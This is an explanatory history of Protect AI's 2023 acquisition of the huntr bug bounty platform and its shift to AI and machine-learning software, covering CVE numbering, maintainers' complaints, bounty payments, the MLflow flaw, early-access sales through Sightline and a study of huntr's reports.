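# Protect AI's 2023 acquisition of huntr and its turn to AI and machine-learning software

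## huntr.dev and Protect AI before August 2023

huntr is a bug bounty platform, a website through which outside researchers report security flaws in software and earn money for the valid ones. The British company 418sec launched it as huntr.dev in early 2020 for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. In August 2023 Protect AI, a Seattle start-up that sells security for machine-learning systems, bought the platform and restricted it to AI and machine-learning software. The security company Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025, and about a year later huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software.

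### Bug bounties and CVE numbers

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding software flaws and reporting them privately, so that the software's maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. The software's owner usually pays the bounty. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, passed $3 million in total payments in 2022, the ninth year of its own programme (GitHub, 2023).

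A few well-known open-source projects also run bounties. The widely used data transfer tool curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 flaws by 2025, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) on the blog daniel.haxx.se. Most projects have far less to spend, and those without funding can only offer a bounty if somebody else pays it. *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug...* (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2024) surveyed 51 maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after a project and fix its flaws. All of them had handled at least one valid report through huntr, but 29 had no sponsorship or public funding and 38 had no background in security.

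The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps a public catalogue with one numbered record per flaw, as Bugcrowd (2022), another bounty company, explained when it gained the right to issue numbers itself. The numbers give security staff everywhere a common name for each flaw. Organisations that can issue them are called CVE Numbering Authorities, or CNAs. Most CNAs can number flaws in their own products, and some can also number flaws that their researchers find in other people's software if no other CNA covers it, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 50 New CVE Numbering Authorities Announced in 2022*. Fluid Attacks, itself a CNA, writes in *CNAs Intelligence* that it has discretion to decide whether an issue counts as a vulnerability.

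CVE records then pass to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). NVD staff add analysis, including the type of weakness and a severity score, according to CWE's *Supplemental Details* (2022). The score runs from 0 to 10, and many companies start by patching vulnerabilities that score 7 or more. Kenna Security's *By the Numbers* (2023) called these scores "notoriously inflated", though Kenna sold a competing way of deciding what to patch.

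### From $25 fixes to paid reports

Adam Nygate, Jake Mimoni and Jamie Slome, the founders of 418sec, explained their idea in *How a startup wants to help secure the open source ecosystem*, a guest post on Amazon's open-source blog. They started from the old argument that open-source code is safe because many people look at it. In their view, people focus on a small number of projects, mostly those with corporate sponsors, which leaves the rest less secure. They thought the existing remedies fell short. Companies could pay developers for new features, run scanners that found known flaws but did not always provide a fix, or sponsor a project every month and hope that help would come when they needed it.

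Through huntr.dev, 418sec at first paid developers to fix vulnerabilities, and later to find new ones. Organisations told 418sec which open-source packages they depended on, and 418sec offered bounties for fixing vulnerabilities in those packages. Developers received $25 for each fix that 418sec approved. The best contributors could become "sheriffs", who earned money by reviewing other people's fixes.

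huntr.dev was a small operation whose founders built the first version in two weeks, using free cloud-computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The project's public code repository dates from 25 March 2020, according to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCollective*. The founders reported that developers had fixed more than 60% of the listed issues since launch, but they did not give the number of issues, which makes the percentage hard to interpret.

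By about December 2020, the platform had separate processes for disclosing and fixing flaws. According to *huntr.dev*, 418sec's guide to its public database, people disclosing a flaw had to submit two files. One held structured data, such as the affected versions and a severity score, and the other described the flaw and how to reproduce it. The platform published the submission after automatic checks for minimum quality. Anyone could then try to write a fix, working on 418sec's copy of the project so that long discussions would not bother the original project's maintainers.

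This procedure spared maintainers the noise but put a flaw on a public page before anyone had repaired it. 418sec evidently changed the procedure soon afterwards. Ayala and colleagues surveyed maintainers who had dealt with huntr reports from July 2021 onwards, and those maintainers listed private reporting, with publication after the repair, among the platform's useful features.

huntr.dev also changed its payments. By October 2021 it was offering money both for reporting flaws and for fixing them, according to Alan Coopersmith's *3 new CVE's in vim* (2022), a post to an open-source security mailing list. It also stopped tying payments to packages that a sponsor had named. Slashdot's directory entry, *huntr Description*, lists cash, merchandise and credit in CVE records as rewards for finding flaws in GitHub projects of any size.

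The fullest description of the mature scheme is in huntr's *Terms of Service* from April 2024, after the purchase, so some details may be later additions. A researcher filed a report through the website, and huntr passed it to the project's maintainer, who decided whether the flaw was real. If it was, huntr paid the bounty, from a client's money or its own. It could add a bonus, usually 25% of the bounty, for a working fix. Fixes had been huntr's whole product in 2020. Researchers also assigned huntr the rights in their reports and could not raise a flaw with the project through any other channel without permission.

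### How large huntr.dev became

huntr.dev became a CNA in April 2021. The notice in the CVE Program's *New CNA* (2021) gave its scope as "vulnerabilities in third-party code reported to huntr.dev", which is very wide: it could number flaws in software that it had no part in making. There were 166 CNAs at the time.

When Protect AI announced the purchase, it described huntr.dev as the world's fifth-largest CNA of 2022. An independent count by Kenna Security, based on the year's 25,093 published CVEs, supports this, listing the most productive CNAs as GitHub, WPScan, Microsoft, VulDB and huntr.dev. The list leaves out MITRE, the organisation at the root of the CVE system, which also takes reports directly. It ranks CNAs by the number of records they published, not by how serious the flaws were.

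Protect AI also said in the announcement that huntr.dev had a network of more than 10,000 security researchers. There is no comparable check for this figure, and Protect AI did not separate researchers who had only registered from those who had filed a valid report.

In *What is the @huntrdev CNA?*, a later tally, RadicalNotion.AI counts 1,582 records that huntr.dev has published since 2021, across 252 vendors. The most common weakness was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a web page run hostile code in a visitor's browser. The product that appeared most often was vim, a text editor that programmers have used for decades. About half of the records are rated high (648) or critical (162) in severity. None appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That may make the records look unimportant, but the evidence is weaker than it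 seems, because Kenna found that just over 4% of all published flaws pose a real risk to organisations.

### What maintainers made of it

vim was also where the complaints started. Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, saw the scheme from two sides. He helped to maintain an open-source project that struggled to find people to fix reported flaws, and he welcomed money for fixes. But he also worked on an operating system that bundles other people's software, and there he saw a mismatch: the bounties rewarded people for accepting every bug as a security flaw, and the resulting CVEs flooded the distributors. Even a distributor with no policy of handling every CVE had to answer customers whose auditors asked about each one. He had made the point in October 2021 about three vim CVEs. By mid-January 2022 he could list 21 more for the same editor.

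The payment rules make his worry plausible. A researcher was paid only if the maintainer accepted the report, and the maintainer could collect the bonus for fixing the bug. Neither lost money by labelling an ordinary bug a vulnerability, and other people had to do the extra work.

John Helmert III (2022) made a more technical objection in *huntr.dev CVEs*, a December 2022 message to vim's mailing list, copied to the security team of the Linux distribution Gentoo. His example was CVE-2022-3520. An attacker could trigger the bug only by persuading the victim to start vim with an option that runs a file of commands. Helmert argued that anyone who could do that could already run commands of their choice, so the bug gave the attacker nothing new. Yet the CVE record listed a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability for a fault that let vim read one byte beyond the memory it was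 meant to read. He asked again on 31 December, and the thread contains no reply.

Helmert's example looks like a bad rating, but it does not show that huntr.dev generally rated flaws as more severe than others did. The NVD compared some of huntr.dev's ratings with its own. A severity score combines eight separate judgements, such as how complex the attack is and whether the victim has to do something. In the NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for huntr.dev* (2023), dated 3 August, the two appear to agree on 242 of 320 such judgements, or 75.6%. Where they disagreed, huntr.dev's judgement was not always the more severe. For CVE-2021-3727, huntr.dev had called the attack complex and dependent on the victim's help, and the NVD's analyst rejected both points, which makes the flaw more serious. The average score across huntr.dev's records is 6.8 in RadicalNotion.AI's tally, a little below the 7.19 that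 Kenna gives for all CVEs of 2022.

Maintainers who had used the platform viewed it more favourably than the vim threads suggest. Of the 51 respondents Ayala and colleagues asked to list benefits, 33 mentioned better security for the project. Some of the 17 they interviewed said researchers had found flaws up to ten years old, and one said of the project's own team that "we just don't even have the knowledge nor the expertise nor the time". The sample leans towards satisfied users, though, because it left out anyone who had ignored or rejected every report.

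Even this group reported difficulties, most often low-quality reports and spam, with 22 mentions. Of the 17 interviewees, 11 had received reports that overstated the severity of a flaw. One recalled hunters who would "just check off all the maximums" to see what they could get through. Others felt rushed or feared that the researcher would publish the flaw if they were slow to answer.

A further survey of 90 maintainers, some of whom had used other bounty schemes, ranked these problems. The researchers used the answers to calculate a weight π for each problem, such that the probability of a maintainer rating problem *j* as more important than problem *k* is π_j / (π_j + π_k). The top problem was hunters caring more about money or CVEs than about security, with a weight of 0.141. Duplicate reports had a weight of 0.043, so maintainers would rate the first problem as more important about 77%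 of the time (0.141 / 0.184). Coopersmith had made a similar point in 2021, saying that the incentive that drew security researchers to neglected projects also produced reports that nobody needed.

### Protect AI and its inventory of machine-learning parts

Protect AI was younger than huntr.dev and had much more money. Ian Swanson, Daryan Dehghanpisheh and Badar Ahmed founded it in 2022. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Swanson, the chief executive, had already sold two start-ups: the in-game payments firm Sometrics to American Express in 2011, and DataScience.com, a cloud workspace for data scientists, to Oracle in 2018. He had since led AI work at Oracle and AWS. Ahmed had been an engineering leader at DataScience.com and Oracle, and Dehghanpisheh came from AWS.

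Protect AI raised $13.5 million in seed funding in December 2022, when it had 15 employees. On 26 July 2023 it announced a $35 million Series A round, led by Evolution Equity Partners and joined by Salesforce Ventures. By then it had raised $48.5 million in total and had 25 employees. Its customers were mainly large enterprises in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Investors were also backing several other companies in the field. GeekWire listed Robust Intelligence, which raised $30 million in 2021, and CalypsoAI, which had recently raised $23 million.

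Protect AI's first product, NB Defense, was a free tool for finding security problems in Jupyter notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write much of their code. Its main commercial product, AI Radar, was based on an idea from manufacturing, the bill of materials, which lists a product's parts. A software bill of materials lists the outside components in a program, so that when one is found to be faulty the owner can tell whether the program is affected. A machine-learning system has more kinds of parts. Its supply chain includes code libraries, training data and ready-made models from third parties, and the tools and cloud services that connect them. When it announced its funding, Protect AI argued that even the most advanced companies kept no detailed inventory of this supply chain.

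If a bank were training a model to detect fraud, AI Radar would, by Protect AI's account, first map the system and show staff which tools, data, models and services it contained. The company said AI Radar would then generate a machine-learning bill of materials, listing every component and the other components it relied on. If an engineer replaced a data set or installed a new version of a library, AI Radar would automatically add a time-stamped record of what had changed and who had changed it, which nobody could edit afterwards. Protect AI presented this history as the main difference from an ordinary software bill of materials. The company said AI Radar would also run checks while the bank built its model, looking for leaked passwords or data, malicious code inside model files and breaches of the bank's own security rules.

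A bill of materials lists what is in a system, but somebody still has to find out whether any of it is dangerous. In March 2023 Protect AI presented a flaw in MLflow, a popular open-source tool for managing machine-learning projects. The flaw allowed an attacker without a password to read any file the MLflow server could reach, and potentially to insert code. MLflow's developers issued an update within a few weeks. Until then, a company could have listed MLflow correctly in its bill of materials and still been exposed to the flaw.

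Protect AI's own researchers had found that flaw, but a company of 25 people could not examine every library, model format and tool that its customers might use. Thousands of researchers were already looking for flaws in open-source code through huntr.dev, which had the authority to assign CVE numbers to what they found.

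## The August 2023 purchase: reasons, scope and bounties

Protect AI announced on 8 August 2023, during the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas, that it had bought huntr.dev. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Novinson (2023), who interviewed Swanson for Information Security Media Group. Protect AI had raised its latest funding partly to pay for research into threats to AI systems.

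Nygate, huntr.dev's chief executive, became Protect AI's head of product for threat research. The Org, a website of company organisation charts, gives the starting date as July 2023 in its profile *Adam Nygate*, which would be shortly before the announcement. Nygate stayed on when Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and the buyer's *Get to know Adam Nygate* lists Nygate as a principal product manager.

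Swanson told Novinson that Protect AI had tried out huntr.dev at the end of 2022 and was impressed by how fast the researchers worked and how deeply they examined AI and machine-learning packages. He did not say how many packages they had looked at or how many flaws they had found. Swanson said Protect AI had always wanted to lead in AI threat research and that a crowd of outside researchers would get it there faster.

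### Open-source code and the Synopsys figures

In its announcement, Protect AI first pointed to how much open-source code AI systems contain. It cited figures from Synopsys, a company that audits software, for the sector Synopsys calls "Big Data, AI, BI, and Machine Learning" (BI is business intelligence, the analysis of company data). Nearly 80% of the code in that sector relied on open-source components, and more than 40% of its codebases (each being all the code for one application or service) contained high-risk vulnerabilities.

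These figures for the AI and data sector are close to the averages in Synopsys' *2023 Open Source Security and Risk Analysis Report* (2023), which covers 1,703 commercial codebases from 17 industries. Across all of them, 76% of the code was open source, and 48% of the codebases that Synopsys checked for security had a high-risk vulnerability. A year later, Synopsys (2024) found high-risk vulnerabilities in 66% of the sector's codebases, against 74% overall. The codebases came mainly from companies going through a merger or acquisition, so they may not represent commercial software in general.

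A bug bounty also does little about the problem Synopsys measured, which was known flaws that companies had failed to patch. It turns up flaws that nobody has reported yet. A company already behind with its updates would benefit more from an inventory such as AI Radar.

### The MLflow example

Protect AI illustrated the danger with the MLflow flaw it had presented in March. MLflow let users specify where a model's files were stored, and later supplied files from that location on request. It did not properly check the location, so an attacker could point it at private files on the server or at storage elsewhere. If those files included the keys to a company's cloud account, the attacker could take over the account and copy the company's data and models.

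According to GitLab's *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), the flaw affected organisations that ran their own MLflow server on an older version and did not limit who could send it requests. Dan McInerney, the Protect AI engineer who found the flaw, spoke too broadly when he told CSO, a security news site, that "basically, every organization that uses this tool" was at risk. Still, CSO reported that MLflow did not require a password by default and that a growing number of its servers were open to the internet.

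The example supports Protect AI's case in part, because it shows that machine-learning tools contained serious flaws, but Protect AI had found this one without a bounty. MLflow's developers fixed it in version 2.2.1 without mentioning a security fix in the release notes, so users had no particular reason to update quickly. The flaw was then reported on huntr.dev only to get a CVE number, according to Vulners' *Local and Remote File Include in MLflow*. Security staff could use that number to look up which versions were dangerous.

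The first fix also failed. By 5 June 2023 there were two ways to bypass it, which MLflow's developers closed in version 2.2.3, according to Protect AI's *Hacking AI* (2023). This is a reasonable argument for having more people attack the same software repeatedly, which a bounty can pay for.

### A shortage of skills or of attention

Protect AI also said that security researchers lacked the AI and machine-learning skills to find such flaws. Two of the employees who checked incoming reports gave a rather different account in *AI Threat Research*, a Protect AI podcast episode from around March 2024. Marcello Salvati estimated off-hand that 99% of huntr's targets were traditional network services and web applications, and advised that anyone who could already test web applications could therefore start on huntr straight away.

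McInerney thought that a bug hunter needed about 30 seconds of machine-learning theory. A developer opens a library, creates a model and trains it on data, and the model can then make predictions from new data. This involves a lot of file handling, which is the useful point for a hunter. Machine-learning tools often take in and process large amounts of data from remote users, whereas an ordinary web application may accept a photograph and store it somewhere safe. An attacker might use any upload or download to overwrite a file or plant a malicious one.

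On this account, AI software lacked attention from security researchers more than it lacked specialists. Salvati suspected that researchers stayed away because they assumed they needed a serious machine-learning background. McInerney had also noticed that many machine-learning engineers had never worked in general software engineering. Some had published small side projects that became popular before anybody tested them. McInerney did not blame them, because developers who stop to test may lose the market to a competitor who doesn't test.

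This is a good argument for paying experienced web hackers to look at AI tools, though the press release makes a different one. Some of the work required more expertise. McInerney advised beginners not to start with memory errors in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, because they would find bugs faster in the web parts of other projects.

### Earlier warnings for customers

Swanson told Novinson that Protect AI's customers would be able to learn of flaws in their machine-learning supply chain weeks before the public did. This was the most direct commercial reason for the purchase, but the announcement did not mention it. By late September 2023, Protect AI planned to connect AI Radar to Hacktivity, huntr's feed of reports, so that customers could see which of their components had flaws and how to fix them.

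Swanson did not explain how the two promises fitted together. Anyone could read the published reports on the Hacktivity page, so copying them into AI Radar would save customers some searching but would not warn them any earlier. Warnings weeks in advance would have to draw on reports that huntr had not yet published. Early warning for customers explains better than any other reason for the deal why a security vendor would pay to find flaws in software it neither made nor sold.

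### Was it the world's first?

Protect AI called huntr the world's first AI and machine-learning bug bounty platform. The idea dates back to at least 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether governments, charities or other third parties could offer bounties when AI vendors would not or could not. Their example was popular open-source machine-learning frameworks, which is close to what huntr covered after the purchase. They did not discuss a security company paying the bounties and selling the findings to its customers.

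OpenAI had already opened a bounty program for its AI products in April 2023, although McInerney pointed out that it excluded prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its instructions or restrictions. That left hunters with the web components around the model. huntr.dev had also accepted machine-learning software before the purchase, as the MLflow report and Swanson's trial show.

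Swanson's narrower claim to Novinson, that this was the first bounty programme focused on finding and fixing flaws in the AI supply chain, is more plausible. OpenAI's programme covered its own products, as did Google's, for which Google (2023) published AI bug criteria in October. A bounty platform for many other people's AI projects, and nothing else, appears to have been new.

### Swanson's request to Congress

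US lawmakers were also considering AI bounties. In late July 2023, before the huntr announcement, the Senate had passed a version of the annual defence act that required the Pentagon to set up a bounty for its AI systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*. A separate proposal, Senate Bill 3050, gave the Defense Department 180 days to develop a programme, if it had the funds. The bill covered only "foundational" AI models that the department was building into its missions and operations.

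Swanson (2023), in *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence*, asked a House cybersecurity subcommittee on 12 December to help widen that bill to all AI and machine-learning assets, which would have included the libraries and tools that huntr covered. Swanson also asked for a government-backed standard for machine-learning bills of materials, which AI Radar produced. Both requests matched Protect AI's business, but the first also addressed a real gap, because an attacker who cannot break a model may still get in through the software around it.

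Swanson's evidence for the request had changed since August. The August announcement gave a figure for the share of code that was open source, but in the testimony Swanson cited Synopsys for the claim that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data systems used open-source software. Synopsys found that at least 92% of systems in every industry contained some open-source code, so Swanson's version understated the dependence.

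The House passed the final defence act, which included a Pentagon bounty for foundational models, two days after the hearing, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023). The act became law on 22 December, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2024 National Defense Authorization Act* (2024). The bounty programme's heading in U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* still refers to foundational AI products within the Defense Department, so Swanson's wider wording evidently was not adopted.

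### What huntr now covered

The new huntr began with more than 125 code repositories, which Swanson described to Novinson as packages, libraries, frameworks and foundation models. At first, though, it covered little of the models themselves. In the 2024 podcast, McInerney said huntr had no bounties on them and gave Anthropic's Claude as an example of something it did not cover.

In a Q&A about the move, huntr gave a working definition of an AI vulnerability, based on whether an attack could lead directly to someone reading or altering a model or its training data without permission. The company added that definitions in the field were still changing.

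The MLflow flaw passes this test because it let an attacker fetch stored models, while a bug that only crashed the same server would fail because it wouldn't let anyone read or change anything. Huntr still accepted reports that failed the test, and paid for traditional software flaws if they affected AI systems. It used the test to decide what to prioritise and which bounties to raise.

huntr promised maintainers of the listed projects larger bounties and help from Protect AI's security team in checking reports. Maintainers had long complained of spam, and huntr said it already heavily penalised people who sent poor reports and let maintainers automatically filter out certain kinds of report. It planned to let them block anyone below a chosen reputation score. Its first goal after the move, however, was to review reports more consistently and be able to publish them when a maintainer did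 not cooperate or respond. That would suit researchers and Protect AI's customers, but some maintainers had already felt rushed under the old arrangement.

### What other projects lost

Projects outside the list could no longer receive private reports through huntr. Their maintainers could still see their old data, but huntr warned that future updates might end that access and advised them to save copies elsewhere. It promised not to change their access until after 30 November 2023.

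huntr would honour the bounty on a report already submitted, provided that someone validated the report by 30 November. Researchers could therefore lose a bounty because of a delay they could not control, as validation often depended on a busy volunteer. New bounties were available only for AI and machine-learning projects on huntr's list. User accounts and ranking points moved to the new site automatically.

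This hurt some projects more than others. Distributors who had complained about the stream of CVEs for vim may have been glad to see it end. Small projects with no security budget lost more, because they had received free reports and sometimes free fixes. In its questions and answers, huntr did not refer them to another bounty platform.

### Three different sums of money

In its announcement, Protect AI offered a $50,000 reward for huntr's first monthly contest, which targeted Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for working with ready-made AI models. It did not say whether the money would go to one winner or be split among several. Novinson separately reported that hunters could receive individual payouts of up to $50,000 for certain types of critical vulnerability, with no stated link to the contest.

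huntr also said that it might multiply a bounty by up to ten if the flaw let someone read or alter a model or its training data. This was a multiplier on the ordinary price, so its value depended on where that price started. A $200 bounty could rise to $2,000. To reach $50,000 through the multiplier alone, a flaw would need a starting price of at least $5,000.

The contest's outcome is hard to trace, but huntr's *Spotlight on zpbrent* profiles one participant, Peng Zhou, an associate professor at Shanghai University who had used the platform since early 2021. When the Transformers contest opened in September 2023, Zhou put considerable effort into the library and found several flaws. In one, the library loaded data with pickle, a Python format that can run hidden commands when a program opens a file. huntr rated the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, and Zhou received $1,500.

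That payment is 3% of the advertised $50,000, and the profile does not make clear whether it came from the contest or the ordinary bounty scheme. In January 2024, SecurityWeek reported another critical flaw in Transformers in a round-up of findings by huntr's members, but did not mention a payment. Protect AI and huntr do not appear to have published a list of winners or the contest's total payout.

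Protect AI did not announce a total budget for bounties either. It promised hackers the highest-paying AI and machine-learning bounties available, but the maximum bounty and the multiplier are not enough to work out what a typical researcher would earn. That would also require the number of valid reports and the amount paid for each.

### How Swanson proposed to measure success

Swanson told Novinson that Protect AI would track how many researchers used the platform and how many vulnerabilities they found and fixed. Swanson expected most of the 10,000 existing researchers to stay, because many had been looking for more chances to work on AI software.

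Huntr moved every account across automatically, so a count of registered users would include researchers who had lost interest in August 2023. A count of people who had filed a valid report since the change would be a much better measure of participation.

The second measure is better, particularly because it includes fixes, but it depends on what counts as a vulnerability. Swanson said huntr's researchers had been finding thousands each year, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,582 CVE records in RadicalNotion.AI's tally, which covers several years. Both figures could be right if most of the findings never received a CVE number, but Swanson did not say what the thousands included. Neither measure reflects how serious the flaws were or whether organisations installed the fixes.

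## What the bounty found and how Protect AI used it, 2023 to mid-2025

### From report to publication

After the purchase, researchers still reported flaws through huntr's website, and maintainers still decided whether the flaws were real. According to huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, only the researcher, the project's maintainers and huntr's administrators could read a report at that stage. If the maintainers did not reply, huntr's staff made the decision within 45 days.

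A maintainer or researcher who fixed the flaw earned a separate bounty. The report automatically entered the publication queue 90 days after it was filed. Maintainers could ask for a reasonable extension, but the guidelines did not require a fix before publication.

The guidelines also addressed some of the old complaints about huntr.dev. Staff marked a report as informative if it had no clear real-world effect and the maintainers took no part in reviewing it. huntr would usually accept a maintainer's decision not to issue a CVE, but could overrule it if the flaw seriously endangered many users.

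Private reporting worked less well when maintainers were slow. In one GitHub thread, a user posted links to three private huntr reports and told the project to fix the bugs as soon as possible. Outsiders could not open the reports, but they now knew the project had serious flaws.

### What researchers found

In early 2024 Dehghanpisheh told SecurityWeek that huntr had received perhaps three reports a week at its launch and now received more than 15 a day. In May Protect AI said the community was finding more than 50 distinct flaws a month. Fifteen reports a day is about 450 a month, so roughly one report in nine led to a distinct flaw. The two figures come from different months, but they suggest that huntr's staff and the maintainers had to read many reports for each real finding.

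SecurityWeek listed eight of the findings. Five were in MLflow, and one of those bypassed an earlier fix, something researchers had already done twice in 2023. The other three were in Hugging Face Transformers, Nvidia's Triton Inference Server (which runs finished models) and Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models. The Transformers and Triton flaws could let an attacker run their own code.

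A later batch covered newer and smaller tools. SiliconANGLE's *Protect AI warns of increasing security risks* (2024) described a flaw in ZenML, a tool for managing machine-learning work, that let an ordinary user gain the server's privileges. Two programs for running chatbots, lollms and AnythingLLM, did not check file locations properly, so an attacker could read or delete files on the server. These were mostly the file-handling mistakes McInerney had told beginners to look for.

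SiliconANGLE also reported that maintainers had at least 45 days to fix these flaws before publication. That is half the period in huntr's guidelines, so Protect AI may have published some findings early.

### Sightline and the 90-day clock

In 2023 Protect AI planned to show huntr's reports inside AI Radar. In May 2024 it launched Sightline, a database of flaws in AI and machine-learning software. The database could also work as a separate product. Anyone could browse the published flaws for free, read advice on fixing them and download some of the scanners that checked a network for vulnerable software.

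Paying customers also got information about flaws that huntr had not yet published. They could connect Sightline to Radar, which compared each flaw with the customer's bill of materials and could block vulnerable components. huntr's terms of service allowed it to share the unpublished information. Under the April 2024 version, researchers gave up their rights in a report, so huntr could pass the information to "any party". A later version assigned the rights directly to Protect AI in return for the bounty.

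The length of the warning depended on how quickly maintainers fixed the flaw. Suppose a researcher reported a flaw on 1 March 2024 and the maintainers released a fix on 30 April, 60 days later. Protect AI could tell Sightline's paying customers that day, 30 days before huntr published the report on 30 May. A fix on 11 March could have given customers 80 days' warning, while a fix on 25 May would have left only five.

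Protect AI advertised an average of about 30 days, but its press release counted the days until a flaw appeared in the NVD, while its product page counted the days until public disclosure. The second is the better measure of what customers were buying, because a flaw can be public for some time before it reaches the NVD.

The product page listed 165 flaws identified in the last 90 days, 56 not yet public, and an average of 31 days' early access. These figures are consistent if Protect AI counted a flaw from the day it entered Sightline. At a steady rate, about 57 of the 165 flaws (165 × 31 / 90) would have entered in the most recent 31 days and would still be private. Another Protect AI page listed 171 flaws, again with 56 not yet public, and 35 days' early access.

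### Who had to wait

The argument for early access is that a fix can help attackers as well as users, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. A customer who hears about the flaw on the day of the fix can update before huntr publishes the details. Subscriptions could also help pay for bounties in projects that have no money of their own.

Other users of the same software had to wait for that warning. They could install the new version but might not know it was urgent, as with MLflow's first fix in 2023. An attacker who read the code would then have known more about the flaw than they did.

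Security organisations disagree about whether to wait after a fix before publishing a flaw. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, publishes the flaws it finds after 90 days, or sooner if the maintainer releases a fix. Under that policy, everyone in the example would have learned of the flaw by 30 April. Under its *vulnerability disclosure policy*, the security consultancy Trail of Bits withholds the details for 30 days after a patch. That is about as long as Sightline's average lead, so a month's delay is not unusual.

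Protect AI's practice is harder to defend because it sold an exemption from a delay that its own subsidiary controlled. huntr's later terms barred researchers and maintainers from disclosing a report until huntr had published it or the project had done so with huntr's agreement. Protect AI therefore had a commercial reason not to shorten the wait. It could have reduced the harm by telling everyone that a release contained an urgent security fix and withholding only the technical details. Nobody appears to have raised this objection with Protect AI in print, and the company presents early access only as a benefit in its material.

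### Model files, Guardian and Hugging Face

Protect AI also used researchers' work in Guardian, a product it had introduced in January 2024 to check models before a company used them. A model file stores a trained model so that other software can load it. The file can contain hidden commands, as pickle files can, or the model itself can have hidden behaviour built into it.

In October 2024 huntr began paying for flaws of this kind, just as Protect AI started scanning the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. In *New top bounty*, huntr offered up to $3,000 for most formats and up to $1,500 for pickle files, whose dangers were already well known. It had not settled on a pricing system, so staff set each payment according to the flaw's severity and effect. They aimed to review reports within 45 days but could not promise a CVE number or a publication date.

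Protect AI could use a report even if huntr never published it. If a report showed a new way to hide commands in a file, engineers could write a check for it that Guardian ran on every model. huntr's later terms reflect this, adding payments for code that detects flaws and allowing huntr to keep parts of a report private.

By April 2025, researchers had sent more than 200 model file reports, and staff had incorporated them into Guardian, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025). By then, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Guardian treated any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, so a flagged model was not necessarily malicious.

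One report described how a malicious model file could run code despite the protections in Keras, a popular machine-learning library. Protect AI said Guardian warned Hugging Face users about affected models before the flaw became public. These warnings were free, but only Guardian's customers could have dangerous models blocked automatically.

The arrangement also helped Protect AI win Hugging Face's business. In huntr's *Together we can make AI safer for everybody*, Hugging Face co-founder Julien Chaumond said huntr's work and Guardian's scanning had made Protect AI "an obvious choice".

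### Ayala and Garcia's study

*Poster* (Ayala and Garcia, 2025), an extended abstract with preliminary results, is the largest independent study of huntr's reports. Ayala and Garcia collected 6,427 reports on open-source software from huntr's public pages. They drew the AI and machine-learning group from projects on Hacktivity between 30 September 2023 and 25 February 2025 and from projects on huntr's bounty list. They compared this group with reports on other software from September 2021 to September 2023.

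Of the AI and machine-learning flaws, 48.6% were rated high severity and 23.6% critical, for a total of 72.2%, compared with 24.6% for all flaws in the NVD in 2022. huntr paid more for serious flaws and its staff set aside many minor ones, so the gap does not necessarily mean that AI software is three times as dangerous. Maintainers had also complained for years that researchers exaggerated severity.

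The most common type of vulnerability, at 11.3%, was path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening files outside the permitted folder. The next most common were poor access control (7.6%), denial of service (5.9%), operating system command injection (5.5%) and stored cross-site scripting (4.2%). All five are familiar from ordinary web software, which supports what Salvati had said about huntr's targets.

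The average review took 85.7 days. Only 3.3% of reviews finished within a month, while 81.5% took one to three months. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025) found much faster reviews, with about half of reports closing within two weeks. Its sample was mainly huntr.dev reports from before the purchase, plus some from HackerOne, another bounty company.

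Ayala and Garcia concluded that AI projects resolve flaws more slowly, but an average so close to 90 days may partly reflect huntr's publication schedule. Their data included when researchers filed reports and when huntr disclosed them, and a maintainer could have fixed a flaw long before disclosure.

### Why so many flaws had no fix

Ayala and Garcia's most striking result is that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI and machine-learning flaws, compared with 99.7% of the others. They took this as a sign that AI flaws are more complex to repair. (The poster that accompanies the abstract says only 0.03% of the other flaws remained unpatched, but 99.7% implies 0.3%.)

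A change in publication rules could produce most of this gap even if the bugs were equally easy to fix. According to Ayala, Tung and Garcia, outsiders could not view a report before the purchase until the maintainers had provided a fix. Public reports collected under that rule would therefore include almost no unfixed flaws.

If maintainers fixed 50 of every 100 valid reports both before and after the purchase, the fix rate among public reports would still fall from 100% to 50%. Under the old rule, the public would see only the 50 fixed reports, while under the 90-day rule it would eventually see all 100.

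Other evidence points to such a change. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / 418sec/huntr issues and pull requests* lists a request for huntr.dev to "differentiate between fixing a report and making it public", which suggests that marking a flaw as fixed published the report. This fits the survey by Ayala and colleagues, in which maintainers valued publication after the fix. There were exceptions. In GitHub's *Trying to get in touch regarding a security issue*, a huntr.dev founder offered to make several reports public if the maintainers agreed.

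When huntr moved to AI software, it said in its Q&A that the submission process remained the same "at its core". But it also said its first goal was to be able to publish reports when maintainers did not cooperate, and these were the reports least likely to have a fix.

huntr's staff could also accept a report when the maintainer never replied, and nobody may have been working on those projects at all. Time matters too. Maintainers of the other software had nearly 17 months after the end of the comparison period to make repairs before Ayala and Garcia finished collecting data, while some of the AI reports were recent.

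The publication rule therefore explains most of the gap better than harder bugs do, particularly because the common flaw types were ordinary. Some real difference may remain, because many AI tools began as side projects and their developers may have moved on. To measure it, researchers would need the reports that huntr.dev never published.

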